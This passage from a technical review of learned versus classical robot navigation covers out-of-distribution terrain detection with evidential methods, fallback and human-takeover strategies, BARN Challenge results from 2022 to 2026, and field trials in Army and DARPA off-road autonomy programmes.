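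In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) tested how well K/S separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. McNamara measured the probability that a random unfamiliar question would get a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the standard evidential method, this probability was between 0.49 and 0.59 for three sets of questions fairly similar to the familiar ones, and 0.90 for mathematics questions. Some earlier results looked much better because the code counted five answer options for the unfamiliar questions and four for the familiar ones, and the extra option alone raises K/S.

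Answering quiz questions with a language model is very different from navigating with a laser scanner, but the pattern is worrying for a robot. A forest may be easy to flag as unfamiliar because it looks nothing like a cardboard maze, but a corridor slightly narrower than the one in the training data is a subtler change that can still make a learned setting fail.

Adding the unfamiliar place to the training data may not solve the problem either. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that a network can't learn from examples to which it assigns zero evidence, because the training signal for them vanishes. The paper proposes a modified method that learns from every example.

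### Unfamiliar ground

Researchers have applied the same family of methods to off-road terrain. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) predicts traction for wheeled and legged robots. Traction is the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed the planner commands, so a robot with a traction of 0.5 moves at half a metre per second when commanded to move at one.

EVORA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about traction. Two patches of grass may look identical but give different traction, and more data won't remove that uncertainty. A patch may also be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the prediction unreliable. EVORA detects this second case with another network that estimates how densely the training data cover terrain with similar features. If the density is below a threshold, the planner adds a penalty to the patch and tends to go around it. APPLI's gate instead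 relies on the classifier's direct output.

The researchers built a simulation from data that a Husky had recorded in two forests. They trained on one forest and tested on two difficult routes in the other, with ten runs per route at each threshold for avoiding unfamiliar ground. Avoiding it raised the success rate by up to 30 per cent, though stricter thresholds made the trips longer. They also trained a Spot, a four-legged robot, on five minutes of walking and sent it into much taller vegetation. It completed all six trips without help when unfamiliar ground was penalised, but without the penalty it got stuck and people had to drive it out.

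A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar can end up taking needless detours. If it has only seen short grass, for example, it might go a long way round a harmless gravel path. *CUSP* (2026) notes that "novelty and hazard do not coincide", since new ground may be safe and familiar ground may become dangerous as the robot drives on it.

PIETRA uses a physics model on unfamiliar ground. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, combine that model with the learned prediction according to

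prediction = (n₀ × physics + n × learned) / (n₀ + n)

where n is the network's evidence for this kind of ground and n₀ is a small fixed amount of evidence for the physics model. Their physics model assumes that taller vegetation slows the robot more. With a maximum height of 20 centimetres, it gives a 15-centimetre bush a traction of (20 − 15)/20 = 0.25. Suppose that a network trained only on flat turf predicts 0.9 for the same bush, and that n₀ is 12. If n is 1, because the bush is unfamiliar, the combined prediction is (12 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.9)/13 = 0.30. On well-known ground, where n might be 108, the learned prediction has 90 per cent of the weight.

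In simulation, PIETRA's prediction error on unfamiliar terrain was 2.78, compared with 3.10 for the physics model alone and 3.35 for EVORA, which falls back to a deliberately uninformative guess. When EVORA instead switched abruptly to the physics model wherever the ground looked unfamiliar, much as APPLI switches to default parameters, the error was 2.95, while gradual blending gave 2.87. A parameter policy could similarly move gradually from a learned speed limit towards the default as its evidence falls, though a blend of two workable settings may not work.

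The physical test used a small radio-controlled car, with training data from ten minutes of driving on flat floor and turf. The car then had to cross an arena with tall fake bushes and a skateboard ramp. Over 20 runs each, PIETRA failed once, EVORA three times and the physics model four times. These counts are too close to rank the methods. EVORA failed all three times because it turned wide to avoid unfamiliar ground and left the arena. The physics model overestimated traction on the plain concrete floor, where the learned model had good data.

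Both systems depend on software that identifies the terrain. The EVORA paper warns that this software may fail if a change of lighting or season makes the test environment look too different from the training data. If the software labels wet leaves as dirt, EVORA looks up the density for dirt, which is familiar terrain, and gives no warning. The PIETRA test also excluded the localisation errors that may have caused DWA to fail on the Jackal, because an external motion-capture system supplied the car's position.

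### In what order should the robot fall back?

A robot that detects something unfamiliar can return to its default parameters, slow down or stop, call for a human takeover, and later learn from a new demonstration. These responses are listed from the quickest and easiest to the slowest. APPLI automates only the first, and the others need additional software or a person.

Returning to the default takes effect almost at once and removes the risk of a badly chosen learned setting. It doesn't help where the default itself is the problem, as in the Jackal's maze corridor. The engineer also chose the default with particular conditions in mind, so it may not suit others. A top speed of 0.50 metres per second may be safe on carpet but too fast on ice.

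Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. This is usually safer indoors, but not always outdoors. According to *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a moderate speed can be hazardous on some terrain where both a higher and a lower speed are safe. A rule that halves the speed whenever confidence drops could therefore slow a robot from a safe speed to a hazardous one. Stopping avoids this if the robot has room to stop before the hazard, but it then needs a way to continue.

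In the off-road trials of *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), an operator took over when an all-terrain vehicle was about to enter impassable terrain or had taken a route to a dead end. The operator drove it to a point just past the wrong decision, and the software resumed from there. The software did not learn from the takeover, so the vehicle could make the same mistake at the next fork.

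Learning from a takeover requires under an hour of computing, and learning from a full demonstration requires about eight hours. The recording can therefore improve the next run, but only a person who is connected and watching can save the current one. Calling human demonstration a "fallback" for unfamiliar places conflates these two kinds of help, neither of which is available to a robot alone in a forest.

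### Who is watching, and when should the robot ask?

The robot can return to the default and slow down using only its own computer, but a remote takeover needs a working radio link. The APPL trials didn't test what happens when that link fails, since a researcher followed the robot on foot. APPLV also depended on a connection to the server that supplied its settings. If that connection dropped, the planner could keep using the last setting it received, which might be a fast one from an open space. A timeout that restores the default would be a simple remedy, similar to the one Chen and Chandra built into their safety filter for outdated ratings.

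Even with a perfect link, the supervisor needs time to notice the problem and reach for the joystick. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At the Jackal's default speed of 0.50 metres per second, it travels 0.75 metres before the person reacts and another 0.13 while braking. At 1.59 metres per second, the learned limit for open space, it travels 2.4 metres and then 1.3, so the higher learned speed makes the robot harder for a person to rescue.

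The delay also affects the training data. *CUSP* notes that methods that learn from interventions label the moment of takeover or its outcome, when the person has already recognised the danger. A detector trained on these labels learns to raise the alarm late. APPLI's rewinding partly avoids this, but the person still has to judge where the trouble began.

There is little direct evidence on supervisors' attention. Wang and colleagues used the rescue-only version to represent a supervisor who is distracted or inexperienced. In the 300-course study, losing the improvements cut the average time saving from about 17 per cent (the corrected figure) to 1 per cent. This is a useful estimate of how much the missed lessons reduce the time saving, but it assumes that the supervisor catches every serious failure, so it doesn't measure how often someone in the third hour of a quiet shift would miss one.

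Instructions to supervisors can have the same effect as inattention. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes a winter trial of a full-scale all-terrain vehicle on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, in which the safety operator was told to intervene only if a collision appeared imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. That rule makes the intervention counts easier to compare, but a robot that learned from those interventions would have only rescues as training examples.

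If people can't watch the robot all the time, it has to ask for help. *AnyTraverse* (2025) calls an operator when it has low confidence in the ground ahead or when the scene is unlike earlier ones. In tests on recorded off-road data, it called less often as it became more familiar with an environment. This is the intended result, but it isn't enough to show that the robot has become more competent, because an overconfident robot also stops calling. The number of failures without a call matters just as much.

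A sensible rule for asking compares the costs. If p is the probability that the robot will fail without help, it should call when

p × cost of a failure > cost of a call

assuming that the call prevents the failure. If a failure costs 20 minutes and a call costs the operator one, the robot should call whenever p exceeds 1 in 20. An evidential score can't be used directly as p. A confidence of 0.33 says little about how often the robot fails at that score, so engineers would have to run the robot and count. The counts would come from familiar places and might not hold in new ones, where the robot most needs to ask.

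When APPLI's confidence is low, it returns to its default parameters without alerting anyone. Wang and colleagues note that a robot may in effect ask for help by starting its recovery manoeuvres, but by then it is already stuck.

### Which parts of the robot's behaviour stay predictable?

A robot is predictable to the extent that someone who knows its software and can see its surroundings can tell what it will do. That person might predict which commands it will never issue, which setting it will choose, or how the trip will turn out. Distribution shift affects these three kinds of prediction differently.

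Limits on commands hold up best in a new environment. If an engineer caps the top speed at 1 metre per second, the planner won't command more than that in a forest, even if it was trained in a maze. Limits that refer to obstacles hold as long as the sensors detect the obstacles. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) compared a humanoid robot's learned navigation with and without a control barrier filter, using ten pairs of start and goal points. The robot never collided with solid obstacles like those in training. Without the filter, it collided twice with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out and four times with thin hanging tubes, which give very weak LiDAR returns. With the filter, it didn't collide with either. Ten trials without a collision can't rule out a collision rate as high as one in four, but the results support keeping a hard check outside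 the learned component.

The choice of setting is much less predictable in a new place, because it depends on how a neural network responds to scans unlike those in its training data. APPLI limits the consequences by choosing from a short list of settings, each of which an engineer can test before deploying the robot. APPLR and APPLV can output any values within a range, including combinations that nobody has tested.

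Simple rules don't necessarily make a robot's trip predictable. On APPLI's unseen physical course, the default parameters never changed, yet the robot's times varied widely because it sometimes got stuck. With the learned settings and the gate, the times hardly varied, so an observer could have predicted its arrival much more easily, even though it would have been harder to tell which setting it was using at a given moment. The course was made of familiar parts, however, and none of the APPL trials measured whether arrival times are also more predictable on new terrain.

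## Does the hybrid outperform purely classical and purely learned navigation?

Learned settings improve DWA on cluttered courses with stationary obstacles, but stronger classical planners and some networks that output motion commands directly still beat it. Most of this evidence comes from the BARN Challenge, a contest held every year since 2022 and open to classical, learned and hybrid navigation.

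Every team uses a Jackal robot with a 2D laser scanner that covers 270 degrees. In the first round, the organisers run each team's software ten times on each of 50 simulated courses that the teams have never seen. The best teams then go to a conference and send a real Jackal through three courses made of cardboard boxes.

### How a simulated run earns its score

The score compares the robot's time, AT, with an ideal time, OT, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the Jackal's top speed of 2 metres per second. A run that reaches the goal without a collision scores

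OT / clip(AT, 2 × OT, 8 × OT)

where "clip" raises any time below 2 × OT to that value and lowers any time above 8 × OT to that value. A failed run scores 0.

If the shortest route is 8 metres, for example, OT is 4 seconds. A robot that takes 10 seconds scores 4/10 = 0.40. Any successful run under 8 seconds scores 0.50, the maximum, and any over 32 seconds scores 0.125. A robot that finishes eight of its ten runs in 10 seconds each and crashes in the other two averages 0.32.

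The score therefore depends heavily on speed. A robot limited to 0.50 metres per second, the Jackal's default under DWA, needs at least four times the ideal time, so it can't score more than 0.25 even if it never crashes.

### The 2026 simulation round

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 teams entered the competition and 12 received a score. The winner, IN2BOT from the Beijing Institute of Technology, averaged 0.4975 over 500 runs. Since no run can score more than 0.5, at most two of those runs failed.

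The organisers also publish scores for six baselines, which are existing systems that teams can compare themselves with. The contest's web page, BARN Challenge, gives these figures:

| System | What issues the motion commands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | Classical planner | 0.4975 |
| LfLH | Network trained on imagined obstacles | 0.4354 |
| e2e | Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0.4083 |
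| APPLR-DWA | DWA with learned settings | 0.3052 |
| E-Band | Elastic-band planner | 0.2832 |
| Fast DWA | DWA with faster fixed settings | 0.2047 |
| Default DWA | DWA with default settings | 0.1656 |

APPLR-DWA, the only hybrid baseline, scores 84 per cent higher than DWA with default settings and 49 per cent higher than the faster version of DWA. It also narrowly beats the elastic-band planner. But both learned baselines clearly beat it, and 11 of the 12 scored entries in 2026 finished above it, with scores between 0.3119 and 0.4975.

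This is a poor result for one hybrid, which combines a 2021 learning method with a weak planner. In *Decremental Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of DWA, which checks for collisions against the latest laser scan instead of a costmap. With fixed settings and a top speed of 1 metre per second, it scored about 0.45 on the 300 public BARN courses. The contest uses separate, hidden courses, but the gap in scores is so wide that rewriting the planner probably helped more than learning its settings did.

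A better planner also helps the hybrid. In the APPLV tests by Lu and colleagues, APPLR scored 0.296 with DWA and 0.404 with DDP. The DDP score would put APPLR about level with the e2e baseline.

### The 2026 finals

For the finals, the organisers built courses from 200 boxes that left the robot only a few centimetres of clearance. On each course, a team had five minutes to set up and then made one "cold" run without tuning. The team could then make five timed runs within 20 minutes, later extended to 25, and adjust its software between them. The best three timed runs on each course counted, and a successful cold run earned a bonus.

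Four teams competed, all with classical systems. The table shows how many of the six runs on each course succeeded, including the cold run. The last column gives the robot's average time divided by that of a person driving the same course by remote control.

| Team | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Counted runs | Time relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 of 9 | 5.1 |
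| EW-Glab | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 9 | 2.9 |
| Team Robo | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 9 | 2.6 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 | – |

IN2BOT won by completing 7 of its 9 counted runs, but the scoring left out most of its failures. It completed only 7 of 18 runs in all, although it had failed at most twice in 500 simulated runs. It was also about five times slower than the human driver. Only 1 of the 12 cold runs succeeded, EW-Glab's on the second course.

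The order of the top two teams was partly due to radio interference. Teams needed a wireless link to set the robot's goal and adjust its parameters, and the crowd at a nearby robot race disrupted it. After two courses, EW-Glab led IN2BOT by five counted runs to four. On the third course, IN2BOT had no interruptions, but EW-Glab's slot coincided with a semi-final of the race, and the team couldn't connect to its robot for most of the session. Some of its six failures there may have had little to do with navigation. Since every finalist was classical, the interference doesn't affect the comparison with learning.

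IN2BOT's software first finds a route with A*. Its local planner then divides the laser scan into directions, finds the gaps wide enough for the robot, and picks a heading that balances the direction of the route, the previous heading and the clearance from obstacles. A fuzzy controller, which blends hand-written rules such as "slow down before a sharp turn", sets the speed and turn rate.

A final barrier layer can override any command. It monitors a zone in front of the robot, and the size of the zone depends on the robot's speed. If an obstacle enters the zone, the layer stops forward motion and turns the robot towards the more open side. The team describes this as a simple rule rather than a control barrier function.

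### Winners from 2022 to 2026

| Year | Teams entered | Winner of the finals | Approach | Counted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | UT AMRL | Classical | 8 of 9 |
| 2023 | 10 | KUL+FM | Classical | 9 of 9 |
| 2024 | 6 | LiCS-KI | Learned | 6 of 9 |
| 2025 | 9 | RRSL | Classical | 7 of 9 |
| 2026 | 17 | IN2BOT | Classical | 7 of 9 |

The counts don't show whether navigation has improved, because the organisers made the courses harder in 2024 and again in 2026. In *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022), they concluded that navigation in highly constrained spaces was "far from being a solved problem". In *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023), they saw progress towards systems that work on many courses without adjustment. The cold runs of 2026 show that this work is unfinished.

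The 2024 winner, LiCS-KI, is the best evidence for pure learning, though it relied heavily on classical work. Its network learned by copying KUL+FM, the classical planner that had won the year before (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The team added random noise to KUL+FM's commands while recording it in simulation, so the recordings included recoveries from small errors. The network then scored 0.4762 in simulation, compared with 0.4641 for KUL+FM. In the finals it was the fastest system and completed all ten runs on the first two courses, but none on the third. LiCS-KI still followed a route from A*, and a hand-written safety check could slow the robot, turn it on the spot or back it up.

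In 2023, the second-placed team, INVENTEC, also used learning, basing its system on LfLH. The 2025 final was all-classical partly because the LiCS-KI team couldn't compete. It had entered a new version of its system trained by reinforcement learning, but its representative fell ill at the conference (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). No finalist used machine learning in 2026 either, and no similar accident was involved that year.

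The 2025 final also shows that simulation scores are poor predictors of physical performance. RRSL came seventh of nine in simulation, with a score of 0.3558, but won the final. In physical tests by Lu and colleagues, the rewritten DWA that had scored so well in simulation failed all ten runs.

### Why the organisers think classical systems win

Xiao and colleagues argue that very tight courses favour classical systems because they are robust and easy to explain, verify, debug and, above all, tune. Ease of tuning is especially useful under the rules, because a team with 20 minutes on a course can lower a speed limit or widen a margin between runs but can hardly retrain a network.

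UVA AMR, a 2025 finalist, used a planner that enlarged every obstacle on the map by a fixed distance, similar to an inflation radius. The team found this distance to be one of the most important settings in the finals, because the robot hit boxes when the distance was too small and got stuck when it was too large. APPL adjusts this kind of parameter automatically.

On the first course in 2025, the organisers required every team to make its five runs without any tuning. RRSL completed all five, and the other three teams completed none. The organisers and teams then agreed to allow tuning again and introduced the cold run as a bonus.

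The organisers have since called for systems that need no tuning or that tune themselves without an expert. The contest's lead organiser, Xuesu Xiao, also leads the APPL work, so the call supports his own line of research, and his laboratory's team, RobotiXX, came second in 2025. However, the cold runs are good evidence of the need for automatic tuning whoever reports them, and the contest doesn't look biased towards APPLR-DWA, which it ranks below two learned baselines. The finals have not shown that APPL meets the need, because no learned system of any kind has run in them since cold runs began.

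### Learning settings or learning commands

The 2021 study by Xu and colleagues compares hybrid and end-to-end learning more directly than the contest does. In its physical trials, learned parameters performed better than learned commands, and its simulations suggest why.

The researchers trained each network on 10, 50 or 250 BARN courses and tested it on those courses and on 50 new ones. With only 10 training courses, the command network did best on the courses it had trained on, finishing about 25 seconds faster than default DWA, but it failed badly on new ones. The parameter networks performed only slightly worse on new courses, presumably because DWA still handled obstacle avoidance.

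After training on 250 courses, both kinds of network were about 10 seconds faster than default DWA on new courses. The command network still had the lowest success rate and the most collisions. The study counted any approach within 30 centimetres of an obstacle as a collision.

Default DWA also completed all nine physical runs, but slowly. The table shows the average time for successful runs and the number of successes out of three. One parameter network received laser scans and the other received a costmap.

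| Course | Default DWA | Parameters, from laser | Parameters, from costmap | Commands, from laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 26.5 s (3) | 12.4 s (3) | 11.7 s (3) | 11.3 s (3) |
| Medium | 29.8 s (3) | 24.2 s (3) | 14.7 s (3) | 15.2 s (1) |
| Hard | 53.7 s (3) | 23.4 s (3) | 19.0 s (3) | none (0) |

In this experiment the hybrid beats both alternatives. It is as reliable as the classical planner and, with the costmap, either faster than the command network or nearly as fast. The costmap probably helped because it combines many scans, which smooths out the noise of a real sensor.

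The conditions were not entirely equal. All the networks used the same learning algorithm and training courses, but the researchers took the algorithm's settings from APPLR and changed only one of them for the command network. Settings that worked for choosing planner parameters may not have suited a network that drives the robot directly. The classical baseline was also weak because nobody had tuned DWA for the courses.

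The contest's e2e baseline, from later work by members of the same group, supports this doubt. It issues commands directly and scores 0.4083, well above APPLR-DWA. The 2021 study therefore shows that learning settings needs fewer training courses than learning commands, but not that a well-trained command network must do worse on new courses.

### Newer comparisons

The cleanest test of hybrid against classical is the one that Lu and colleagues ran for Adaptive Dynamics Planning. They gave the same planners either a fixed schedule for simulating the robot's motion or a learned one, and left everything else unchanged. These are the success rates on 225 simulated courses at a top speed of 2 metres per second:

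| Planner | Fixed schedule | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|
| DWA | 73.9% | 82.2% |
| MPPI | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| Log-MPPI | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Complete navigation system | 93.1% | 99.1% |

Every planner did better with a learned schedule than with a fixed one. With MPPI, learning cut collisions from 17.6 to 0.3 per cent of runs but raised timeouts from zero to 6.4 per cent. The gains are probably real, even though the researchers discarded the best and worst runs on each course. The choice of planner made a bigger difference, though. Log-MPPI, an MPPI variant that relied on a costmap, did far worse with a learned schedule than any other planner did with a fixed one.

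*Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared classical and learned navigation on 100 difficult BARN courses. The paper's own system is a hand-written program that helps a robot get out of dead ends. It proposes temporary goals nearby, scores them on six criteria (such as whether the robot can reach them safely), and passes the best one to a local planner. An optimiser found the program's eight numerical settings in about an hour and a half, and they stayed fixed after that.

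| System | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DWA, tuned for BARN | 61% | 0.302 |
| DRL-DCLP, a learned network | 71% | 0.348 |
| RRSL's 2025 winner | 82% | 0.381 |
| Program with DWA | 86% | 0.419 |
| Program with DRL-DCLP | 86% | 0.403 |
| Program with a simple controller | 88% | 0.419 |

None of these systems used a global planner. The program brought DWA and the learned network to the same success rate, so dead ends probably caused much of the original difference between them. Global planners also narrowed the gap between learned and classical systems. In results Gu and colleagues took from an earlier paper, DRL-DCLP with a global planner succeeded in 88 per cent of runs and the classical KUL+FM in 86 per cent, and both scored 0.388.

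The comparison doesn't include an APPL method, and the researchers were testing their own program. But it suggests that automatic tuning can also be useful for finding good fixed settings for a well-designed program, without a neural network choosing new ones as the robot moves.

### What cardboard boxes leave out

BARN is a hard test of precise driving around stationary objects that a laser scanner can see. The scan already contains nearly everything a planner needs, so learning can only improve how the robot uses it. The rules also let experts tune their systems between runs, which removes most of the advantage of a hybrid meant to make experts unnecessary.

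The finals also require all software to run on the robot's own computer, which has a modest Intel i3 processor and no graphics card. In its physical trials, APPLV ran on a separate server with a graphics card, so it couldn't enter the finals in that form.

Learning has more to contribute in other tasks. Outdoors, a planner without learned perception may lack the information it needs to choose between kinds of ground. The same applies to robots among people, where a good path depends on what others are doing as well as where they are standing. Xiao and colleagues accept that camera input, off-road driving, social settings and groups of robots may be better reasons to use learning than their own courses.

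The contest provides little evidence either way on moving obstacles. The organisers also run entries through DynaBARN, a set of simulated courses with moving obstacles, but the scores don't affect the ranking. Few teams prepare for these courses, so the organisers plan to use only stationary obstacles for the foreseeable future. In 2025 the learned LiCS-KI scored 0.1125 on DynaBARN and the classical RobotiXX scored 0.1042. The best score in 2026 was 0.1236, from Team Robo's classical planner, which predicts where obstacles will move.

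## How far have such stacks been used in the field?

Stacks that join learned terrain costs to a hand-built planner have driven hundreds of kilometres off-road in military experiments. But no public source shows APPL in fielded military or commercial equipment. Robotaxis carry paying passengers every day, but they usually combine learning and rules differently.

### The Army alliance and RoMan

The Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance was a ten-year programme that began in 2010. The Army Research Laboratory worked with universities, companies and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) to turn remote-controlled military robots into more autonomous teammates. The Husky that learned to keep to the edge of a road came out of this work.

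The alliance first hoped to build a single "super-fancy cognitive architecture", as its manager, Stuart Young, recalled in AFCEA's *Technologies Come Together for Army Robots*. That proved too difficult, so the researchers developed separate abilities instead. In one late demonstration, they deliberately gave a robot bad instructions, then corrected its driving, and the robot adapted its model on the spot. Young said the approach "fundamentally works" but still had "a lot of brittleness".

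The alliance's most ambitious robot was RoMan, a tracked machine with two arms, built to clear obstacles from roads. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers test human-like robots* (2019) reports that RoMan cleared debris, dragged a tree limb and took a bag out of a closed container during exercises in Pennsylvania. The article gives no failure rates, but *Human-Scale Mobile Manipulation Using RoMan* (Kessens, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) gives detailed results for similar tasks.

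RoMan's navigation was hand-built, with a global planner, a local planner and a map made from LiDAR. Neural networks recognised known objects in camera images. RoMan used human demonstration to plan arm movements, not to drive. To teach it to open the container, a person moved a simulated gripper with a computer mouse, because the real arms were too stiff to guide by hand. The arm's planner then searched for a movement as usual, but with an extra penalty for departing from the demonstrated one.

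In the road-clearing test, RoMan had to drive to a branch or a steel barrier, grasp it, drag it aside and continue. The researchers compared 25 autonomous runs with 10 in which an operator drove the robot and started each action. Grasping and arm planning remained automatic in both.

| | Operator driving | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without an intervention | 50% | 16% |
| Runs with at most one | 60% | 64% |
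| Runs with at most two | 90% | 92% |
| Average interventions per run | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Average time | 3 min 26 s | 2 min 43 s |

Kessens and colleagues emphasise the second row, where autonomy did better, but its 16 runs out of 25 are practically the same rate as the operator's 6 out of 10. They also conclude that autonomous runs were significantly less likely to finish without help. Their test treats the operator's 50 per cent success rate as exact, although it comes from only ten runs. Comparing 5 successes in 10 directly with 4 in 25 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.05, which is much weaker evidence.

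Autonomy saved time mainly because nobody had to start each action, which took about four seconds. Navigation itself was always faster under remote control.

When an autonomous run went wrong, an experienced operator restarted software or hardware (53 per cent of interventions), drove the robot past the problem (40 per cent) or changed a parameter (7 per cent). Most of the trouble had little to do with planning. Better planner settings would not have fixed the overheating gripper, the camera mount that slipped out of calibration, or the wheels' distance measurements, which the team discovered during the tests were off by about 20 per cent. Kessens and colleagues describe no step in which the robot learned from the operator's corrections.

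The container task went more smoothly, and 56 per cent of 25 runs succeeded without help. However, the hand-built navigation couldn't reliably place the robot close enough to the container, so the researchers started each run with the container within reach.

### What followed the alliance

The laboratory's next programme, Artificial Intelligence for Maneuver and Mobility (AIMM), focuses on off-road driving, learning from human guidance, and tactical behaviour such as using cover. Udam Silva, who manages AIMM, said in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's article *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) that vehicles could now drive themselves through dense vegetation "at operational speeds". The article doesn't give those speeds, the distances covered or the number of interventions.

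Human correction was part of the Army's plans well before that. U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020) describes a three-year project with the University of Texas at Austin. In its example, a Soldier finds a river in friendly territory before a mission and drives the loaded robot across by remote control. The Soldier repeats this until the software estimates that the robot can cross safely alone. The estimate matters because learning in the field changes the robot after the Army has approved it, so the approval may no longer apply. The researchers planned to move from simulation to testing on a Clearpath Warthog by mid-2022. The laboratory's 2025 and 2026 accounts of its robotics work don't report a result from such a test.

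APPL's published trials also fall short of what was planned. The U.S. Army wrote in 2020 that researchers had tested APPLD on an experimental Army vehicle and would later test it outdoors with Soldiers driving. The vehicle was the Jackal, and later APPL trials were still run on obstacle courses.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) cites Overland AI, which develops off-road autonomy for military vehicles, as evidence of the laboratory's influence. According to this account, laboratory researchers approached Byron Boots in 2018 after seeing his work on small radio-controlled cars. Boots co-founded Overland AI in 2022. Much of the company's technology matured in a larger programme run by another agency.

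### RACER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) program from 2021 to early 2026. DARPA supplied identical off-road vehicles, and teams from Carnegie Mellon University, JPL and the University of Washington wrote the software. The initial target was to keep up with a tank. Young, by then RACER's manager, put that at an average of about 28 kilometres per hour in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*.

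Young said the teams used inverse reinforcement learning, deep learning to interpret the terrain, and self-supervised learning, in which a robot generates its own training examples. JPL's software turned camera and LiDAR data into a map of how risky each patch of ground was. According to *RoadRunner* (2024), the hand-built planner MPPI then searched a map 100 metres across for a fast route, trading time against risk and smoothness.

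JPL also put learning inside the planner's simulation. *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024) describes a learned model of the vehicle's motion that looks up the terrain under each wheel along every simulated path. The planner has safety constraints, such as those to reduce the risk of rolling over. But if the learned model underestimates how far the vehicle slides on mud, the planner applies those constraints to a path the vehicle won't follow.

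Processing time was another limit. JPL's original software took over half a second to turn sensor data into a risk map, and a vehicle moving at 12 metres per second covers more than 6 metres in that time. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) presented a neural network that predicts the map more directly in about a tenth of a second, during which the vehicle covers about 1.2 metres. A vehicle using the network completed a 400-metre course at up to 12 metres per second, although the original software still supplied the map of the nearest ground. The researchers left a comparison of interventions over tens of kilometres for later.

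DARPA's own experiments covered much longer distances:

- In the first, in March 2022, the teams made more than 40 autonomous runs of about 3 kilometres each at just under 32 kilometres per hour, according to DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022).
- In March 2023, the vehicles drove with nobody on board for the first time. DARPA's *RACER’s Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* (2023) reports 396 kilometres in the Mojave Desert in 24.6 hours, with speeds reaching about 40 kilometres per hour. A safety operator followed in another vehicle.
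- In late 2023, the teams drove over 240 kilometres in Texas at up to 48 kilometres per hour. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) notes that they had no data from the area beforehand and no practice on arrival.

The top speeds overstate how fast these vehicles travel over long distances. The 2023 desert experiment covered 396 kilometres in 24.6 hours, an average of 16 kilometres per hour, which is a little over half the tank's top speed. The Texas experiment is the best public evidence that such stacks can work on unfamiliar ground, and it is a much harder test than a rearranged course of cardboard boxes. DARPA wrote of "reducing any interaction" in the first phase and set lower intervention rates as a goal for the second, but none of these reports says how often a person had to step in, so we can't tell how well the stacks worked.

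Soldiers used the technology towards the end of the programme. In October 2025, an engineer brigade used a 12-ton RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through minefields. A month later, an armoured cavalry regiment sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise. In DARPA's *RACER's Finish Line* (2026), Young said retraining a model for a new environment now took a day instead of weeks.

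RACER research also led to two companies, Overland AI from the University of Washington and Field AI from JPL. In August 2025, Overland AI announced that the Army had chosen it for a programme to evaluate autonomy on Infantry Squad Vehicles (ASDNews, 2025). Soldiers already use these vehicles, so the evaluation is a step closer to service, but it doesn't mean the Army has issued the software to units.

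### A trial that counted interventions

Field AI and Carnegie Mellon University published the kind of count that DARPA left out. *TravSUITE* compares four versions of a stack on the snowy 1.4-kilometre course mentioned earlier. In three versions, neural networks supply a terrain cost and a maximum speed for every patch of ground, and MPPI plans the path. The fourth uses a hand-designed cost formula, whose weights the researchers tuned with inverse reinforcement learning.

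Three of the versions also complete the map, predicting what lies in places the sensors can't yet see.

| Source of terrain costs | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, without map completion | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Hand-designed formula, with map completion | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Network, with map completion | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Network, with map completion and adjustable caution | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

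The last version was the only one to avoid every man-made obstacle, including traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. It is more cautious at high speed and accepts more risk at low speed, which helps the vehicle get out of difficult spots. But if the vehicle has slowed because the ground is dangerous, the same rule could make it take more risk there.

The published figure of 80 per cent fewer navigation errors seems to include collisions twice, since they are already among the interventions. Interventions alone fell from 4 to 1, or by 75 per cent. The hand-designed formula also needed only one intervention and was the fastest of the four. The trial had too few events to show whether learned costs are better than a carefully designed formula that uses the same learned map.

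### Road vehicles put the rules around a learned driver

In many newer road vehicles, a neural network proposes the car's path and a separate layer checks it, an arrangement that resembles the Simplex architecture. In January 2026, Nvidia described the software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end learned stack running in parallel with a classical safety stack. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, wrote in December 2025 that a separate onboard layer validates the paths its AI models generate.

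Where a hybrid stack computes a = G(x; π(x)), a checked driver computes

a = C(x, F(x))

where the network F proposes a command and the check C either accepts it or replaces it.

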